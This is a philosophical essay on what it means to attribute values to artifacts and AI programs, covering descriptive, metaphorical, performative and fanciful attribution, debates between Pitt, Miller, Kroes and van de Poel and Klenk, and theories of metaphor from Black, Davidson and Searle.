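# Attributing values to artifacts: description, metaphor, performative speech and make-believe, and whether computation alone can carry a value

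## What it can mean to say that an artifact has a value

People often speak of things they have made as if those things had values. Critics have called a bridge racist, a bank may advertise software that values fairness, and users may tell one another that a chatbot cares about honesty. To attribute a value to a thing is to say or think that it has that value, whether or not it does. Philosophers of technology have long disputed what such remarks mean. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller observes that most academic writers on technology now reject the view that artifacts are neutral, but that it remains unclear whether claims about values in technology are factual or only figures of speech.

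The dispute is sharper when the artifact is a computer program. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2024) deny that values can be in code, but they decline to say that nobody can attribute values to AI considered purely as computation. They write that people attribute values to all kinds of things "descriptively, metaphorically, performatively, fancifully", and that any artifact can be described in many ways, perhaps infinitely many. Their list ends in "etc.", and they don't define any of the four modes.

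People can clearly attribute a value to a program, since they can attribute anything to anything. Whether a listener learns something about the program from an attribution depends on what the speaker was using the words to do and on what "value" and "has" mean, so the missing definitions matter.

### Values and artifacts

In psychology, a value is roughly something that a person or group regards as important. The psychologist Milton Rokeach defined values in 1973 as lasting beliefs that one way of acting, or one end state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. Shalom Schwartz, who built on Rokeach's work, described them in 1994 as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as "guiding principles in the life of a person or other social entity". Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, explains what this involves. Someone who values honesty cares about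 it wherever it is at stake, judges other people by it, ranks it above or below kindness, and has to trade one off against the other when they conflict. She may seldom think about it consciously. Schwartz's phrase "other social entity" could also cover a company or a public agency.

Writers on technology often use a thinner notion of value. For Miller, a value is anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. It need not be linked to action, and he says he can value the beauty of mathematics without any motivation to practise it. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) keep the link with action and treat values as whatever ranks the options in a decision and moves the chooser toward the best of them.

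The choice between these definitions comes close to settling whether a machine can have values before anyone has looked at one. Schwartz, in *Understanding values*, ties values inextricably to feeling, and by that standard a program without feelings has no values of its own, however it behaves. If having values requires only ranking options, a great many programs qualify. Swoboda and Lauwaert recognize that their own approach could count too many artifacts as having values. They deny that a cash machine has the value of honesty embedded in it, even though it displays the correct balance every time, because it operates on no representation of honesty. The psychologists and the philosophers share the idea that a value marks some things as mattering more than others. Whether a value must also involve feeling is a separate question, better left open here.

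"Artifact" is easier to define, though it has borderline cases. On the standard philosophical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry traces back to Aristotle, artifacts are objects that someone makes intentionally for a purpose. The maker must intend the object, so shavings from a woodcarving do not count. The maker must also modify some material, which rules out a stick that someone picks up and throws for a dog. Finally, the object must have a purpose, which rules out scraps of paper that someone tears up for no particular reason. A path that people wear into the grass between a kitchen and a vegetable garden is an artifact only if someone meant to make it, even though an unintended path could be identical. Software is intangible, but philosophers have proposed it as an artifact, and a program that a bank commissions to assess loan applications easily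 meets the conditions about intention and purpose.

### Three senses of "having a value"

Steinert notes that most psychologists now distinguish "value" in the singular, a quality that an object has or that people attribute to it, from "values" in the plural, the goals and principles that people consider important. This distinction separates two senses in which a thing might have a value. A thing is valuable if someone regards it as important or worth having. It holds a value if it itself treats something as important and is guided by it, as a person may be guided by honesty. An intermediate sense is important for artifacts. A thing embodies a value if its design or workings favour something that people value. "Carrying a value" can mean either embodying or holding one when the difference does not matter.

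Any of the three can occur alone. Take a kitchen knife that a cook inherited from her grandmother. It has rusted, it no longer cuts, and she would not part with it for any money. The knife is valuable. Its workings favour nothing, because it has stopped working, and it is guided by nothing. Miller passes on a similar example from the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes: a rare stamp may be valuable, but it embodies no value on account of its rarity, since rarity is not one of its physical properties. (A sharp knife is a harder case. It serves equally well for feeding someone and for killing him, and accounts of embodied value differ over what to say about such things.)

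Van de Poel and Kroes give a sea dike as an example of an artifact that embodies a value. Its function is to keep the water out, and that function is hard to separate from the value of safety against flooding. Suppose the villagers behind the dike think it an eyesore, do not believe the sea will ever rise, and would gladly see it gone. The dike still protects them, and they still value safety, so it embodies safety without being valuable in the sense that someone regards it as worth having. Nor does the dike hold safety as a value, since nothing matters to it.

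Someone can hold a value without embodying it. Consider a witness who cares deeply about honesty but has a terrible memory. He never lies, but his testimony repeatedly misleads courts. Honesty guides him, yet the way he works does not favour the truth that people want from a witness, and he is not valuable to anyone as a witness.

More than one sense can also apply to the same artifact, as when a town is proud of a dike that works, but none of the senses can be inferred from another. Evidence that customers love a program does not bear on whether it treats them fairly, and evidence that it treats them fairly does not settle whether fairness matters to it. The vocabulary in the literature makes these mistakes easy. Miller writes that an archer may embody excellence, while Swoboda and Lauwaert use "embody" for agents that represent moral values and choose by them, which is partway to holding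 a value.

### Two things that people call AI

The term "AI" is also ambiguous. Johnson and Verdicchio say it can refer to computational artifacts (algorithms, programs, computers and robots) considered apart from the people and institutions around them, or to sociotechnical systems, which combine such artifacts with the people, organisations, rules and meanings they work with. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, name three basic components of any sociotechnical system: technologies, human agents, and institutions (social rules, whether laws or habits). They add that AI brings in further components, because some of its technical parts can learn from their surroundings and adapt.

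In their example, a government agency uses an algorithm to find possible welfare fraud. The algorithm meets an accepted measure of fairness, but the agency may still treat citizens unfairly. That depends on whether officials can depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency prioritizes catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can object, supply further evidence or appeal to someone independent. "The system is fair" can therefore be true if "the system" means the algorithm, but false if it means the agency that runs it.

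### One sentence in four modes

Johnson and Verdicchio do not define the four modes, so the definition of the descriptive mode has to come from the philosophy of technology, and the definitions of the other three from the philosophy of language, including its work on metaphor, speech acts and make-believe. A single sentence can show how the modes differ. Suppose four people say, "This lending program values fairness," about a program that scores loan applications for a bank, each in a different mode.

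In descriptive attribution, a speaker means literally that an artifact has a value, and the claim is true or false depending on what the artifact is like. For example, an auditor might end a report on her tests of a program by saying that it "values fairness". Her tests are evidence about what the program embodies, so a careful reader will take her to mean that the way the program works favours fairness. She would need other evidence to claim that it holds fairness as a value.

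She should also tell her readers which kind of fairness she measured because, as Kudina and van de Poel point out, the many metrics of fairness conflict. Suppose that 100 people apply from the north of a town and 100 from the south, and that 80 of the northerners and 50 of the southerners would repay. A program that approved exactly those who would repay would treat all good borrowers alike, but it would approve 80% of the north and 50% of the south. To bring both rates to 65%, even a program with perfect foresight would have to refuse 15 northerners who would repay and lend to 15 southerners who would not. An auditor who compares approval rates will fault the first program, and one who checks whether good borrowers have equal chances will fault the second, though both auditors' results can be accurate.

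In metaphorical attribution, the speaker does not mean the words literally and uses them to point to a likeness or to guide how the hearer thinks of the thing. Suppose an engineer says the same words while showing a new colleague a term in the code that lowers the program's performance score in training whenever the gap between districts grows. He is comparing the program to a fair-minded loan officer so that his colleague will understand what the term is for, and he does not mean that anything matters to the program. Although he is not speaking literally, his comparison would be a bad one if it led his colleague to expect the program to notice an injustice that nobody wrote a term for. Swoboda and Lauwaert remark that even the standard vocabulary of the debate is metaphorical, since none of the scholars who argue over whether technology is "laden" with values thinks that values are physically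 attached to it.

The bank's board says the sentence by voting it into an official charter for the program. J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who introduced the idea of a performative utterance, had in mind cases such as naming a ship, making a bet or leaving a watch to one's brother in a will. In the passage that *John Austin on performative utterances* excerpts, he says that speaking the words in the right circumstances is doing the thing, not describing it. He also asserts as obvious, in the text that *How to Do Things with Language* reproduces, that such utterances are neither true nor false. They can fail in other ways, however. EBSCO's *How to Do Things with Words by John Langshaw Austin* explains his distinction between a misfire, where the procedure is wrong or incomplete and the act is void, and an abuse, where the act goes through but the speaker lacks the appropriate intentions.

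In a performative attribution, someone with the right authority or agreement makes something so by saying it. The board's vote makes fairness an official standard for the program, which managers must answer to and a refused applicant can cite in a complaint. It doesn't change the code or any applicant's score. If the board had no quorum, the vote misfires and creates no standard. The standard does exist if the directors voted properly but never meant to enforce it, though they have then abused the procedure.

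The last example is a child playing bank on her mother's laptop. She tells the applicants, a stuffed bear and a stuffed rabbit, that the lending program values fairness and will give them the same amount. This is fanciful attribution. The sentence is true in the game, and she does not assert it outside the game, so her mother would not refute her by explaining how the scores work. The sentence could still be false within the game, for example if the two players had agreed a minute earlier that the program was a wicked troll.

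| Mode | Speaker | What the speaker vouches for | What would show the utterance to be wrong or make it misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Auditor | The program's workings favour fairness, by a measure she can name | Test results that go the other way on that measure |
| Metaphorical | Engineer | A likeness between the program and a fair-minded person that helps the hearer understand the code | The likeness is absent, or it leads the hearer to expect what the program does not do |
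| Performative | Board | Authority to set the standard, and the intention to keep to it | No authority or a faulty vote, so that the act is void; no such intention, so that the act is valid but defective |
| Fanciful | Child | Only what holds in the game | A clash with what the players have agreed to imagine |

Real utterances usually mix these uses. If the law gives the auditor power to certify lending software, her signature under the sentence both reports her findings and confers a status. Even if her tests contain an error, the certificate stays in force until someone revokes it. The engineer's metaphor relies on the factual claim that the code contains a certain term, and he would be wrong about that if a colleague had deleted the line last week.

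Hearers can take an utterance in a mode that the speaker did not intend. A customer who finds the charter on the bank's website may read it as a test result and believe something that nobody has tested. A journalist who overhears the engineer may report that the bank has built a program with a conscience. Johnson and Verdicchio allow that a team of computer scientists may agree to call some lines of code an instance of a value if that helps the work, but they warn that the same way of speaking misleads people outside the team. Asking what would make the speaker take the words back is often the quickest way to identify the mode. The auditor will name a test result, the board will name a further vote, the engineer will probably offer a better comparison, and the child will complain that someone is spoiling the game.

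## Descriptive attribution: when "this artifact embodies a value" states a fact

The auditor would take back her claim if a test contradicted it, so she assumes that something about the lending program makes the claim true or false. People who call a bridge racist often make the same assumption about the bridge. Miller doubts that such talk is only figurative, but he thinks philosophers have mostly failed to defend the assumption. In his view, they refine the thesis that technology is neutral and then point to an artifact whose values look obvious to them, which gives readers who don't see those values no reason to agree.

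The claim that an artifact embodies a value has to be stronger than the claim that it makes a moral difference, which hardly anyone denies. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, retells an example from Peterson and Spahn in which a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, intending to set off an atomic bomb. If the bomb is there, ten million people die, and if the suitcase is empty, nobody is hurt. The bomb's presence affects the moral assessment of what happened, but someone who thinks artifacts are value-neutral can accept this and still hold that the only values in the story are the terrorist's.

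A sentence can also be literally true of an artifact partly because of things outside it. "This key opens the front door" is literal, but a locksmith can make it false by changing the lock, without touching the key. So whether value claims are true or false at all is a separate question from how much their truth depends on the artifact itself.

### Pitt's argument for neutrality

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, published the most developed defence of neutrality in 2014. Miller reconstructs its central argument, and Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, examine the definition of value on which it rests. Put together, the steps are these:

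1. A value is "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" by a person or group, and it motivates them to act.
2. Artifacts endorse nothing, and nothing motivates them.
3. An artifact could still contain a value in a significant sense, but only if someone could identify the value empirically from the artifact.
4. Nobody can identify values in that way.
5. So artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

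Pitt does not want to win the argument at step 2. He grants that he would win by default if he simply declared values to be the wrong sort of thing for artifacts to have. Costa and Andrade reply that his definition does this anyway. If a value is whatever moves someone to act, it is a mental state, which rules out artifacts before anyone has examined one. Miller makes the same complaint, and it is fair, though Pitt's definition is quite a good account of what it is to hold a value. His opponents claim only that artifacts embody values, which, as Costa and Andrade point out, is not the same as having them. Steps 1 and 2 can therefore be true even if artifacts do embody values.

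Steps 3 and 4 do bear on it. Pitt's example is the Long Island overpasses that the planner Robert Moses allegedly built low to keep buses from carrying Black New Yorkers to the beaches. Langdon Winner made the story famous in 1980, but historians have disputed it, and Miller treats it as true only for the sake of argument. Pitt imagines a blueprint of an overpass and asks his opponent to point to the value. One number gives the height of the bridge and another the depth of the roadbed. Why should the first be racist and the second not? In the finished structure he finds bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

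The question about colour and weight would also count against a bridge's ability to carry a forty-ton truck. No arrow on a blueprint points to that ability, but engineers can work it out from the dimensions and the materials. His question about the two numbers is better, because anyone who says that a bridge embodies a value needs a principled way of picking out the features that matter.

Miller also rejects step 3, because he thinks it confuses whether a value is present with whether someone can detect it. He describes a blind woman who values excellence in archery. She may be unable to recognise a good archer, but the archer is still excellent. He adds that values in technology are often effective because people do not notice them. A law that kept Black visitors off the beaches would probably have met opposition, while a low bridge could keep them away without attracting notice. Values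 therefore need not be easy to see, but anyone who attributes one to an artifact still needs evidence. Miller accepts this, since he goes on to attack step 4 as well.

Pitt takes another argument more seriously than the one about blueprints. Costa and Andrade quote him distinguishing three versions of neutrality: that artifacts contain no values, that they would contain so many that the claim that they contain values is empty, and that nobody can tell because nobody knows what values look like. He mainly defends the second. An artifact results from many decisions by many people, each with their own values, and its users bring more. His university's football stadium means prestige to the president and a possible career to the players. One person sees the F-16 fighter as a means of killing and another sees it as a marvel of engineering. Picking one of these values as the artifact's own would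 be arbitrary.

Costa and Andrade answer that an artifact has a function, which does not include the motives of the people around it. A chair is for sitting on, even if someone throws it in a fight or the carpenter made it only to pay his rent. This addresses the problem that people have many motives, but it does not show that artifacts embody values, because holding a crowd that watches football is a function and not obviously a value. Costa and Andrade allow that Pitt may be right that artifacts do not embody values, though they argue that people can still judge an artifact morally by the goal it was made to serve.

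### Designing for a value

In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) try to connect function with value. On their account, which Tollon quotes, an artifact embodies a value when its makers designed it for that value and the properties they gave it have the potential to achieve or contribute to the value in appropriate conditions, the most important of which is proper use.

The sea dike meets both conditions. Engineers designed it for safety from flooding, and its height and mass hold the water back. If a dishonest contractor had filled it with loose sand, it would meet only the condition about design. A natural sandbank may protect the coast just as well, but it embodies no value because nobody designed it.

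On this account, an ordinary kitchen knife embodies neither health nor murder, however often people use it to promote one or commit the other. Its function is to cut. Cutting vegetables may serve health, but health is not part of that function, and the knife's makers designed it for neither health nor murder. If a manufacturer rounded off the tip to prevent stabbing, the knife would embody safety, because the shape would be intended for safety and would contribute to it.

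Rarity makes a stamp valuable, but the stamp does not embody that value. If a dealer found a million more copies in a warehouse, the stamp in a collector's album would lose most of its value overnight, although its paper and ink would be unchanged. A dike, by contrast, would hold back as much water as before even if engineers built a million more elsewhere.

A speed bump outside a school shows why Kroes and van de Poel separate three things people might mean by the value of an artifact. The intended value is the one designers aim at, the embodied value is the one the design gives the artifact the potential to achieve, and the realised value is the one that comes about in use. Suppose a council builds the bump to keep children safe. If the bump is so flat that cars cross it at full speed, the council intended safety but the bump does not embody it. A properly built bump does embody safety,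 even if it delays an ambulance one night and a patient dies, because one death in unusual circumstances is poor evidence about what the bump is apt to do.

It would be different if most drivers swerved onto the pavement to avoid the bump. The council could insist that swerving is not proper use and that the bump still embodies safety, however many pedestrians were injured. The words "in appropriate conditions" let the account set aside freak accidents, but people can also use them to dismiss any evidence against a value claim. To keep the claim refutable, whoever makes it has to state the conditions in advance and include drivers' ordinary behaviour among them.

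On this account, "this artifact embodies safety" is literally true or false, but its truth depends partly on the artifact's history. A lending program that scored well on some measure of fairness by luck would not embody fairness, so the auditor's tests are not enough. She would also have to read the design documents or interview the engineers to establish whether anyone designed the program to contribute to fairness.

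### Klenk's objections and the appeal to affordances

Michael Klenk, whose argument Tollon reports and extends, thinks this reliance on history is a mistake. Nobody can observe a designer's intentions directly. An investigator can try to infer them from the artifact, but many different intentions could lead to the same design choice. Written records help where they exist, but even complete records may not settle the matter. For example, one engineer might design an artifact and another might copy it exactly for a quite different purpose, with each recording their own purpose. The two objects are physically identical, but on the intentional account they may embody different values, and it is unclear whose intentions should count.

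Klenk also objects that values fixed by past intentions cannot change. Imagine that engineers reclaim the land on the seaward side of an old dike, so that it no longer holds back water, and people use it as a footpath for the next century. On an intention-based account, the dike can lose the value of safety because it no longer contributes to it, but it can never gain the value of recreation because nobody can change the purpose its builders had. Tollon worries that if the designers' intentions determine a technology's values, those values seem to be in the designers' heads, and there is little point in saying that the technology embodies them.

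These objections vary in strength. The difficulty of knowing intentions is practical, and historians and courts often overcome it. It is also not absurd for two identical objects to differ because of their pasts, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. The dike that became a footpath is a harder case. A defender could say that people redesign an artifact when they settle on a new use for it and teach that use to others, but this stretches the meaning of "design" a long way. Tollon's worry seems to merit a concession, because if the value depends on the makers' purposes, it cannot lie wholly in the object.

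Klenk looks instead at what an artifact makes possible. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for the possibilities for action that surroundings offer a creature. People can climb a staircase or, at a crowded party, sit on it. A chimpanzee can crack nuts with a rock, and a lizard can bask on it. On Klenk's view, as Tollon presents it, an artifact can embody a value if it enables valuable actions. Enabling them can be valuable in itself, much as curiosity is worth having for its own sake as well as for what it helps a person find out. An investigator needs no archive, but has to find out what people can do with the artifact and whether that is worth promoting. For example, the old dike embodies the value of recreation once walkers can reach it.

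This account risks implying that artifacts embody far too many values. A kitchen knife makes it easy to slice an onion and easy to wound someone, and with a little ingenuity almost anything can be used to do harm. Pitt's problem of too many values would return as a problem of too many affordances. Tollon helps by grading affordances by force, or how strongly the artifact invites or demands an action, and by separating affordances that are merely available from those that are meaningful to a particular person. For example, the same path is a way out of the forest for one walker and the way home for another.

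Force has the advantage of being measurable. Tollon cites a British change in workplace pensions that enrolled employees unless they opted out, and reports that participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37%. A pension rule is not a material artifact, but an investigator could run the same kind of comparison on two versions of an enrolment form, one with the box already ticked. Tollon's own example is less persuasive. He says that an AK-47 demands lethal use more forcefully than a small handgun does because its designers made it to be as lethal as possible, whereas the handgun's designers arguably had only self-defence in mind. This reasoning relies on the designers' intentions, which the account was supposed to do without. He would have done better to compare what people do when they have one weapon or the other.

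A deeper objection is that affordances are relations and so are not in the artifact. A chair that affords sitting to an adult does not afford it to a newborn. If a thing's value depends on who is using it and where, perhaps the value belongs to the whole situation. That would fit Johnson and Verdicchio's view that values cannot be in code. Klenk replies that a property can depend on possible responses and still be objective. A thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal circumstances, and it stays red when nobody is looking. Tollon makes a similar point about a glass of water, which affords drinking whether or not someone is thirsty enough to be tempted by it.

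This reply shows that affordance claims can be literally true, but not that they are true of the artifact alone, just as the key's power to open the front door does not belong to the key alone. Someone who says that a speed bump embodies safety leaves part of his meaning unstated, because he has in mind drivers in ordinary cars and not a teenager using it as a skateboard ramp. Similarly, the stamp affords its owner a very profitable sale, but would stop doing so if the dealer opened that warehouse. Unless an affordance theorist limits which circumstances count, the stamp will embody the value that Kroes and van de Poel took care to exclude.

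Miller, who defends embodied values, accepts some relativity of this kind. He says an artifact's values depend on a way of ranking states of affairs and on a context of use, so a gun floating in outer space, with neither, is neutral. He thinks he and Pitt disagree about whether, once a context is given, the artifact itself favours some outcomes or only its users do.

### What evidence would refute a value claim

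Miller proposes a Values-Principle that answers Pitt's question about the two numbers on the blueprint. If a function is value-laden, certain physical features of an artifact are necessary to perform it effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features, then the artifact may be said to embody the corresponding values. The height of the overpass therefore matters but the depth of the roadbed does not, because any road needs a roadbed of some depth. Miller notes that Winner began his inquiry by wondering whether there was any reason for the bridges to be so low.

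The philosopher Eric Katz applies this idea to the furnaces in the Nazi death camps. They had more chambers than ordinary crematoria, to speed up the work, and did not keep the ashes of different bodies apart, since no families would come to bury them. It is very hard to think of an innocent reason for these features, so there is almost no room to dispute that the furnaces embodied a value.

City benches with high bars between the seats are a more debatable case. Miller holds that reflection on the bars reveals that their function is to stop homeless people from sleeping there. A transport authority might answer that the bars help elderly passengers to stand up. If that is a reasonable justification, the principle no longer supports the accusation. The parties could then check whether the bars are at a useful height for someone getting up, whether the authority put them on benches in places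 where nobody sleeps, and what the order to the manufacturer specified. The answers could count against either side, which is good evidence that the parties are arguing about a fact.

The claim about the bridges can be tested in the same way. An archive might show that engineers of the period built all their overpasses to that height to save money. That would supply the missing justification and remove Miller's ground for calling the bridges racist. Measurements might also show that ordinary buses fit underneath, so the bridges could not have kept anybody from the beach.

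These findings would weaken the claim to different degrees. Miller offers the Values-Principle as a sufficient but not a necessary condition, so a claim that fails it loses one source of support but may still be true. He mentions a computer camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's, and colour film whose pigments captured light skin better than dark. Neither falls under the principle, yet he thinks both reveal what the makers tacitly assumed about their customers. Discovering that buses fit under the bridges would weaken the claim more, because it would undermine the claim on any account that requires an artifact to be apt to bring about the relevant outcome. Pitt imagines such a case, in which manufacturers respond to the low bridges by building lower buses, so that Black passengers reach the beach after all. Miller leaves open whether an artifact can embody a value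 while in fact promoting the opposite.

Measurement alone cannot show that an artifact's function is value-laden; someone has to make that judgment. Miller replies that scientific observation also depends on theory. Without a theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron is little more than a report of how water drops behave near charged plates. For artifacts, the theories are normative. The comparison is fair up to a point, but two people can agree that a bench stops anyone from lying down and still disagree about whether it embodies cruelty or good order, and inspecting the bench further may not settle their disagreement. Evidence can refute the claim that the bench works against sleepers, but the choice of a value word for that effect is partly a moral question and partly a question of how one chooses to describe the bench.

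Pitt also argues that the claim that artifacts embody values is trivial, because every decision involves values. An engineer choosing between a proven method of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper new one must decide how sure she needs to be that the new one is safe, which depends on how she weighs safety against cost. If the finished ceiling embodies her weighing, Pitt argues, this tells us only that human decisions involve values. Miller answers that artifacts last. Racial attitudes in America changed greatly after Moses built his bridges, but according to Winner, the bridges continued to keep buses out. Similarly, the city would now have to dig up much of the New York subway to make it fully accessible to disabled passengers.

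Longevity makes the claim important but does not by itself make it true. A landslide can also close a road for decades, and nobody thinks the rocks embody a value. Pitt could say that the effects of Moses's values outlived him but the values did not. To resist this, Miller has to show that the bridges differ from the landslide, and the natural way is to say that someone chose the bridges' height for a reason. The Values-Principle therefore relies to some extent on purposes, even when an investigator infers them from the artifact alone, without written records.

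The accounts can also lead to different conclusions about a single case. Costa and Andrade discuss facial recognition programs that performed better on White people than on Black or Hispanic people. Pitt blames the programmers, who trained the programs with biased data. Costa and Andrade think the way the algorithms were made was morally wrong, whether or not anything was wrong with the people who made them. If nobody designed the programs to discriminate, then by Kroes and van de Poel's conditions they do not embody racism, though they may well fail to embody fairness. On the affordance account, the programmers' intentions don't matter. A program that opens a gate promptly for one group and keeps another waiting makes things easier for some users than for others, and that may be enough for it to embody a disvalue. The Values-Principle doesn't settle the case if the lopsided data have a mundane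 explanation, such as the programmers using the photographs they had. So even when everyone agrees on the facts, "This program embodies racism" can be literal on each account but true on one and false on another, and a critic who wants to state a fact has to say which account she means.

None of these accounts gives her grounds to say that the program holds a value. Her evidence would concern what designers wanted, what users can do, or why a feature is there, and she could collect all of it without asking whether anything matters to the program. A well-built speed bump embodies safety by all of these standards, but nobody thinks it cares whether people are safe. Pitt's premise that artifacts endorse nothing might be false of some machine, but the arguments against neutrality give no reason to think so.

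## Metaphorical attribution: speaking of machines as if they cared

People often talk as if complicated machines cared about things, though they wouldn't say that a speed bump cares about safety. A homeowner might say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, or an engineer that the lending program tries to be fair. Taken literally, these remarks attribute desires or values to the machines, but most of the speakers would deny meaning that. Philosophers of language disagree about what the speakers are doing instead, and the answer affects what a listener can hold them to.

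### Black and Davidson on the thermostat

In a metaphor, a speaker talks about one thing (the primary subject) in words that belong to another (the secondary subject). When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, Juliet is the primary subject and the sun is the secondary subject. It seems natural to say that he likens her to the sun, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on metaphor, some philosophers are reluctant to explain metaphor by likeness because it is unclear what the likening amounts to.

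Max Black first presented his interaction view of metaphor in *Metaphor* (1955) and restated it in *More about metaphor* (1977). In the later version, the secondary subject comes with a system of associated ideas, which the speaker projects onto the primary subject. The hearer picks out the ideas that might fit and builds a parallel set of claims about the primary subject. One of Black's examples is "Marriage is a zero-sum game". A zero-sum game is a contest between two opponents in which one can win only at the other's expense, so the metaphor presents marriage as a long struggle in which whatever one partner gains in power, money or satisfaction, the other loses.

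The secondary subject of "The thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees" is a person who wants something. She prefers one state to others, acts to bring it about, and stops when she has it. She minds if somebody thwarts her, and she may sacrifice one want for another. The guest matches these ideas with the thermostat as well as he can. The setting singles out 20 degrees, and the device turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warm enough. Nothing in the device corresponds to minding or sacrificing, so he drops those ideas. Black admits that some correspondences in a metaphor are exact and others loose. For example, the thermostat stops when it is satisfied, if "satisfied" means only that the room has reached 20 degrees. Black also thinks that the comparison can change how people see the secondary subject, so the homeowner might start to think of her own wants as settings.

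Black thinks that a strong metaphor can give an insight that no literal paraphrase preserves. Davidson (1978), in *What Metaphors Mean*, agrees that paraphrase fails, but he thinks it fails because a metaphor means what its words literally mean, "and nothing more", which leaves nothing to paraphrase. The sentence about the thermostat is therefore an ordinary false sentence. The guest sees that it is false, realises that the homeowner cannot be trying to tell him what a thermostat wants, and looks for some other point in her remark. The fact he then notices about the heating is an effect of the sentence, not part of its meaning. Davidson observes that a joke or a bump on the head can also make someone appreciate a fact without stating it.

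Davidson has several arguments for this. If "wants" took on a wider meaning that covered thermostats, then thermostats would literally want things and the metaphor would disappear. If the sentence were short for "The thermostat is like someone who wants the room at 20 degrees", it would be trivial, because everything is like everything else in some way. And people who try to spell out a metaphor never finish, which suggests to Davidson that they are listing what it makes them notice. Much of what they notice is not a fact, just as someone who sees the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck does not thereby learn a fact.

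This last argument is more convincing for poetry than for remarks about thermostats. The homeowner's remark has fairly few implications, and a guest who didn't understand that the heating would come on below 20 degrees would have missed what she was telling him. Davidson accepts that people can sometimes say in plain words what a metaphor makes them notice, but he denies that a metaphor has any content that its author wants to convey and the hearer must grasp. That denial is hard to believe for everyday remarks about machines.

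The two philosophers may be closer than they sound. Camp (2013) points out that Davidson never makes explicit what he means by "mean". Black, for his part, explains that the shifts of meaning he had in mind were shifts in what a speaker and hearer understand by the words on a particular occasion. The dictionary entry for "wants" can stay as it is while the homeowner uses the word to get across something about the heating. (Other theorists treat a metaphor as the start of a small fiction, an approach that John Barnden describes in Barnden and Gargett's *Proceedings of the AISB 2015 Symposium on Computing and Philosophy*.)

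The choice of theory affects how a regulator can assess a company that advertises an assistant that "cares about you" and, when challenged, says it was speaking metaphorically. Davidson notes that the same sentence, with the same meaning, can serve as a metaphor or as a lie, and that a liar can always try to escape by "pleading a metaphor". On his theory, the regulator can't tell which it was from the words themselves and has to find out how the company used them, perhaps from memos about what it hoped customers would believe. Black thinks it is a mistake to call a strong metaphor true or false, or to ask the speaker for evidence, but the regulator can still set out the correspondences it relies on and judge them as one judges a map, for faithfulness and for what they leave out. The advertisement fails that test if it led customers to expect that somebody would notice when they were in distress,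 and nobody does.

### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

Both theories assume that the thermostat does not literally want anything. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle drew a distinction that would explain why. It concerns intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a belief is about something or a desire is for something. Searle compared a person who is thirsty because she has drunk nothing all day, a lawn that is "thirsty" because it has had no water for a week, and a French sentence that means "I am very thirsty".

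A thirsty person's desire to drink has intrinsic intentionality, because she has that desire whatever anyone says about her. A French sentence about thirst has derived intentionality. It really is about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way. A lawn described as thirsty has no desire at all, and people talk as if it had one because dry grass is in some ways like a thirsty animal. Searle insisted that this "as-if" intentionality is not a weak form of real intentionality. If it were, he argued, everything would have a mind, since even water flows downhill as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom.

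The "20" on a thermostat's dial has derived intentionality, because it stands for a temperature only through people reading it that way. The thermostat's intentionality is as-if when we speak as though it wanted the room at that temperature. A chatbot that produces the sentence "I care about honesty" is easier to misjudge. The sentence is about honesty because English speakers use those words to talk about honesty, and it would still be about honesty if somebody printed it on a card. So its meaning does not show that anything in the machine treats honesty as important. Evidence for that would have to come from how the machine works and behaves.

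Daniel Dennett rejected Searle's classification, arguing that human aboutness is itself derived, because natural selection shaped brains much as engineers shape machines. If he is right, the difference between the homeowner and her thermostat is large but still one of degree. Searle's examples are also easy to classify. Almost everyone agrees that a person has desires and a lawn does not, but a fruit fly is a harder case.

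### Telling a metaphor from a literal claim

A listener can often find out what a speaker means even if he cannot settle what values, if any, a machine has. Black shows that a metaphor need not be obviously false when taken literally. If someone says that man is a wolf, and someone else answers that man is not a wolf but an ostrich, the denial that man is a wolf is both metaphorical and literally true. Similarly, a customer who says "The bank's computer doesn't care about me" may be stating a plain fact, but she may also be comparing the computer to a cold-hearted clerk. Black doubts that metaphor has any infallible mark. He imagines a philosopher who promises his children to raise a thumb whenever he is serious, and who might then raise it as a joke.

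The easiest way to test whether a speaker is using a metaphor is to press them, which is useful though fallible. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives the example of a user who may say that a robot knew there was a cup to hand. A wise engineer, if pressed, might hesitate to say that the robot really understood the situation. By "really", Shanahan is asking whether people would still want to use the word once they had learned more about how the thing works, not whether there is a hidden metaphysical fact. If the homeowner opens her thermostat and finds a strip of metal that bends as it warms, she will probably say she never meant that it had wishes. But liars also back down under pressure, and some people who speak in metaphors won't. Black imagines a speaker protesting that he did not call a man *like* an echo,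 but said and meant that the man *is* an echo.

Another test is to replace the mental word with a description of behavior and check whether any meaning is lost. If a homeowner says the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, "The thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it" conveys everything she meant. A similar description of Anna's behavior would lose much of what "Anna wants the room at 20 degrees" means, since Anna would still want it if she could not reach the dial. If the paraphrase loses nothing, the mental word was probably shorthand. Otherwise, the remark may be literal, or it may be one of the metaphors that Black thinks no paraphrase can replace.

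The most informative test is which of the usual inferences the speaker accepts. If Anna wants the room warm, she will be pleased when it warms up, and it would be inconsiderate to open the window without asking her. The homeowner accepts neither conclusion about the thermostat. Shanahan similarly explains that it is harmless to say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that a mail server won't talk to the network, because nobody asks the watch to get it right next time or tells the server to try harder.

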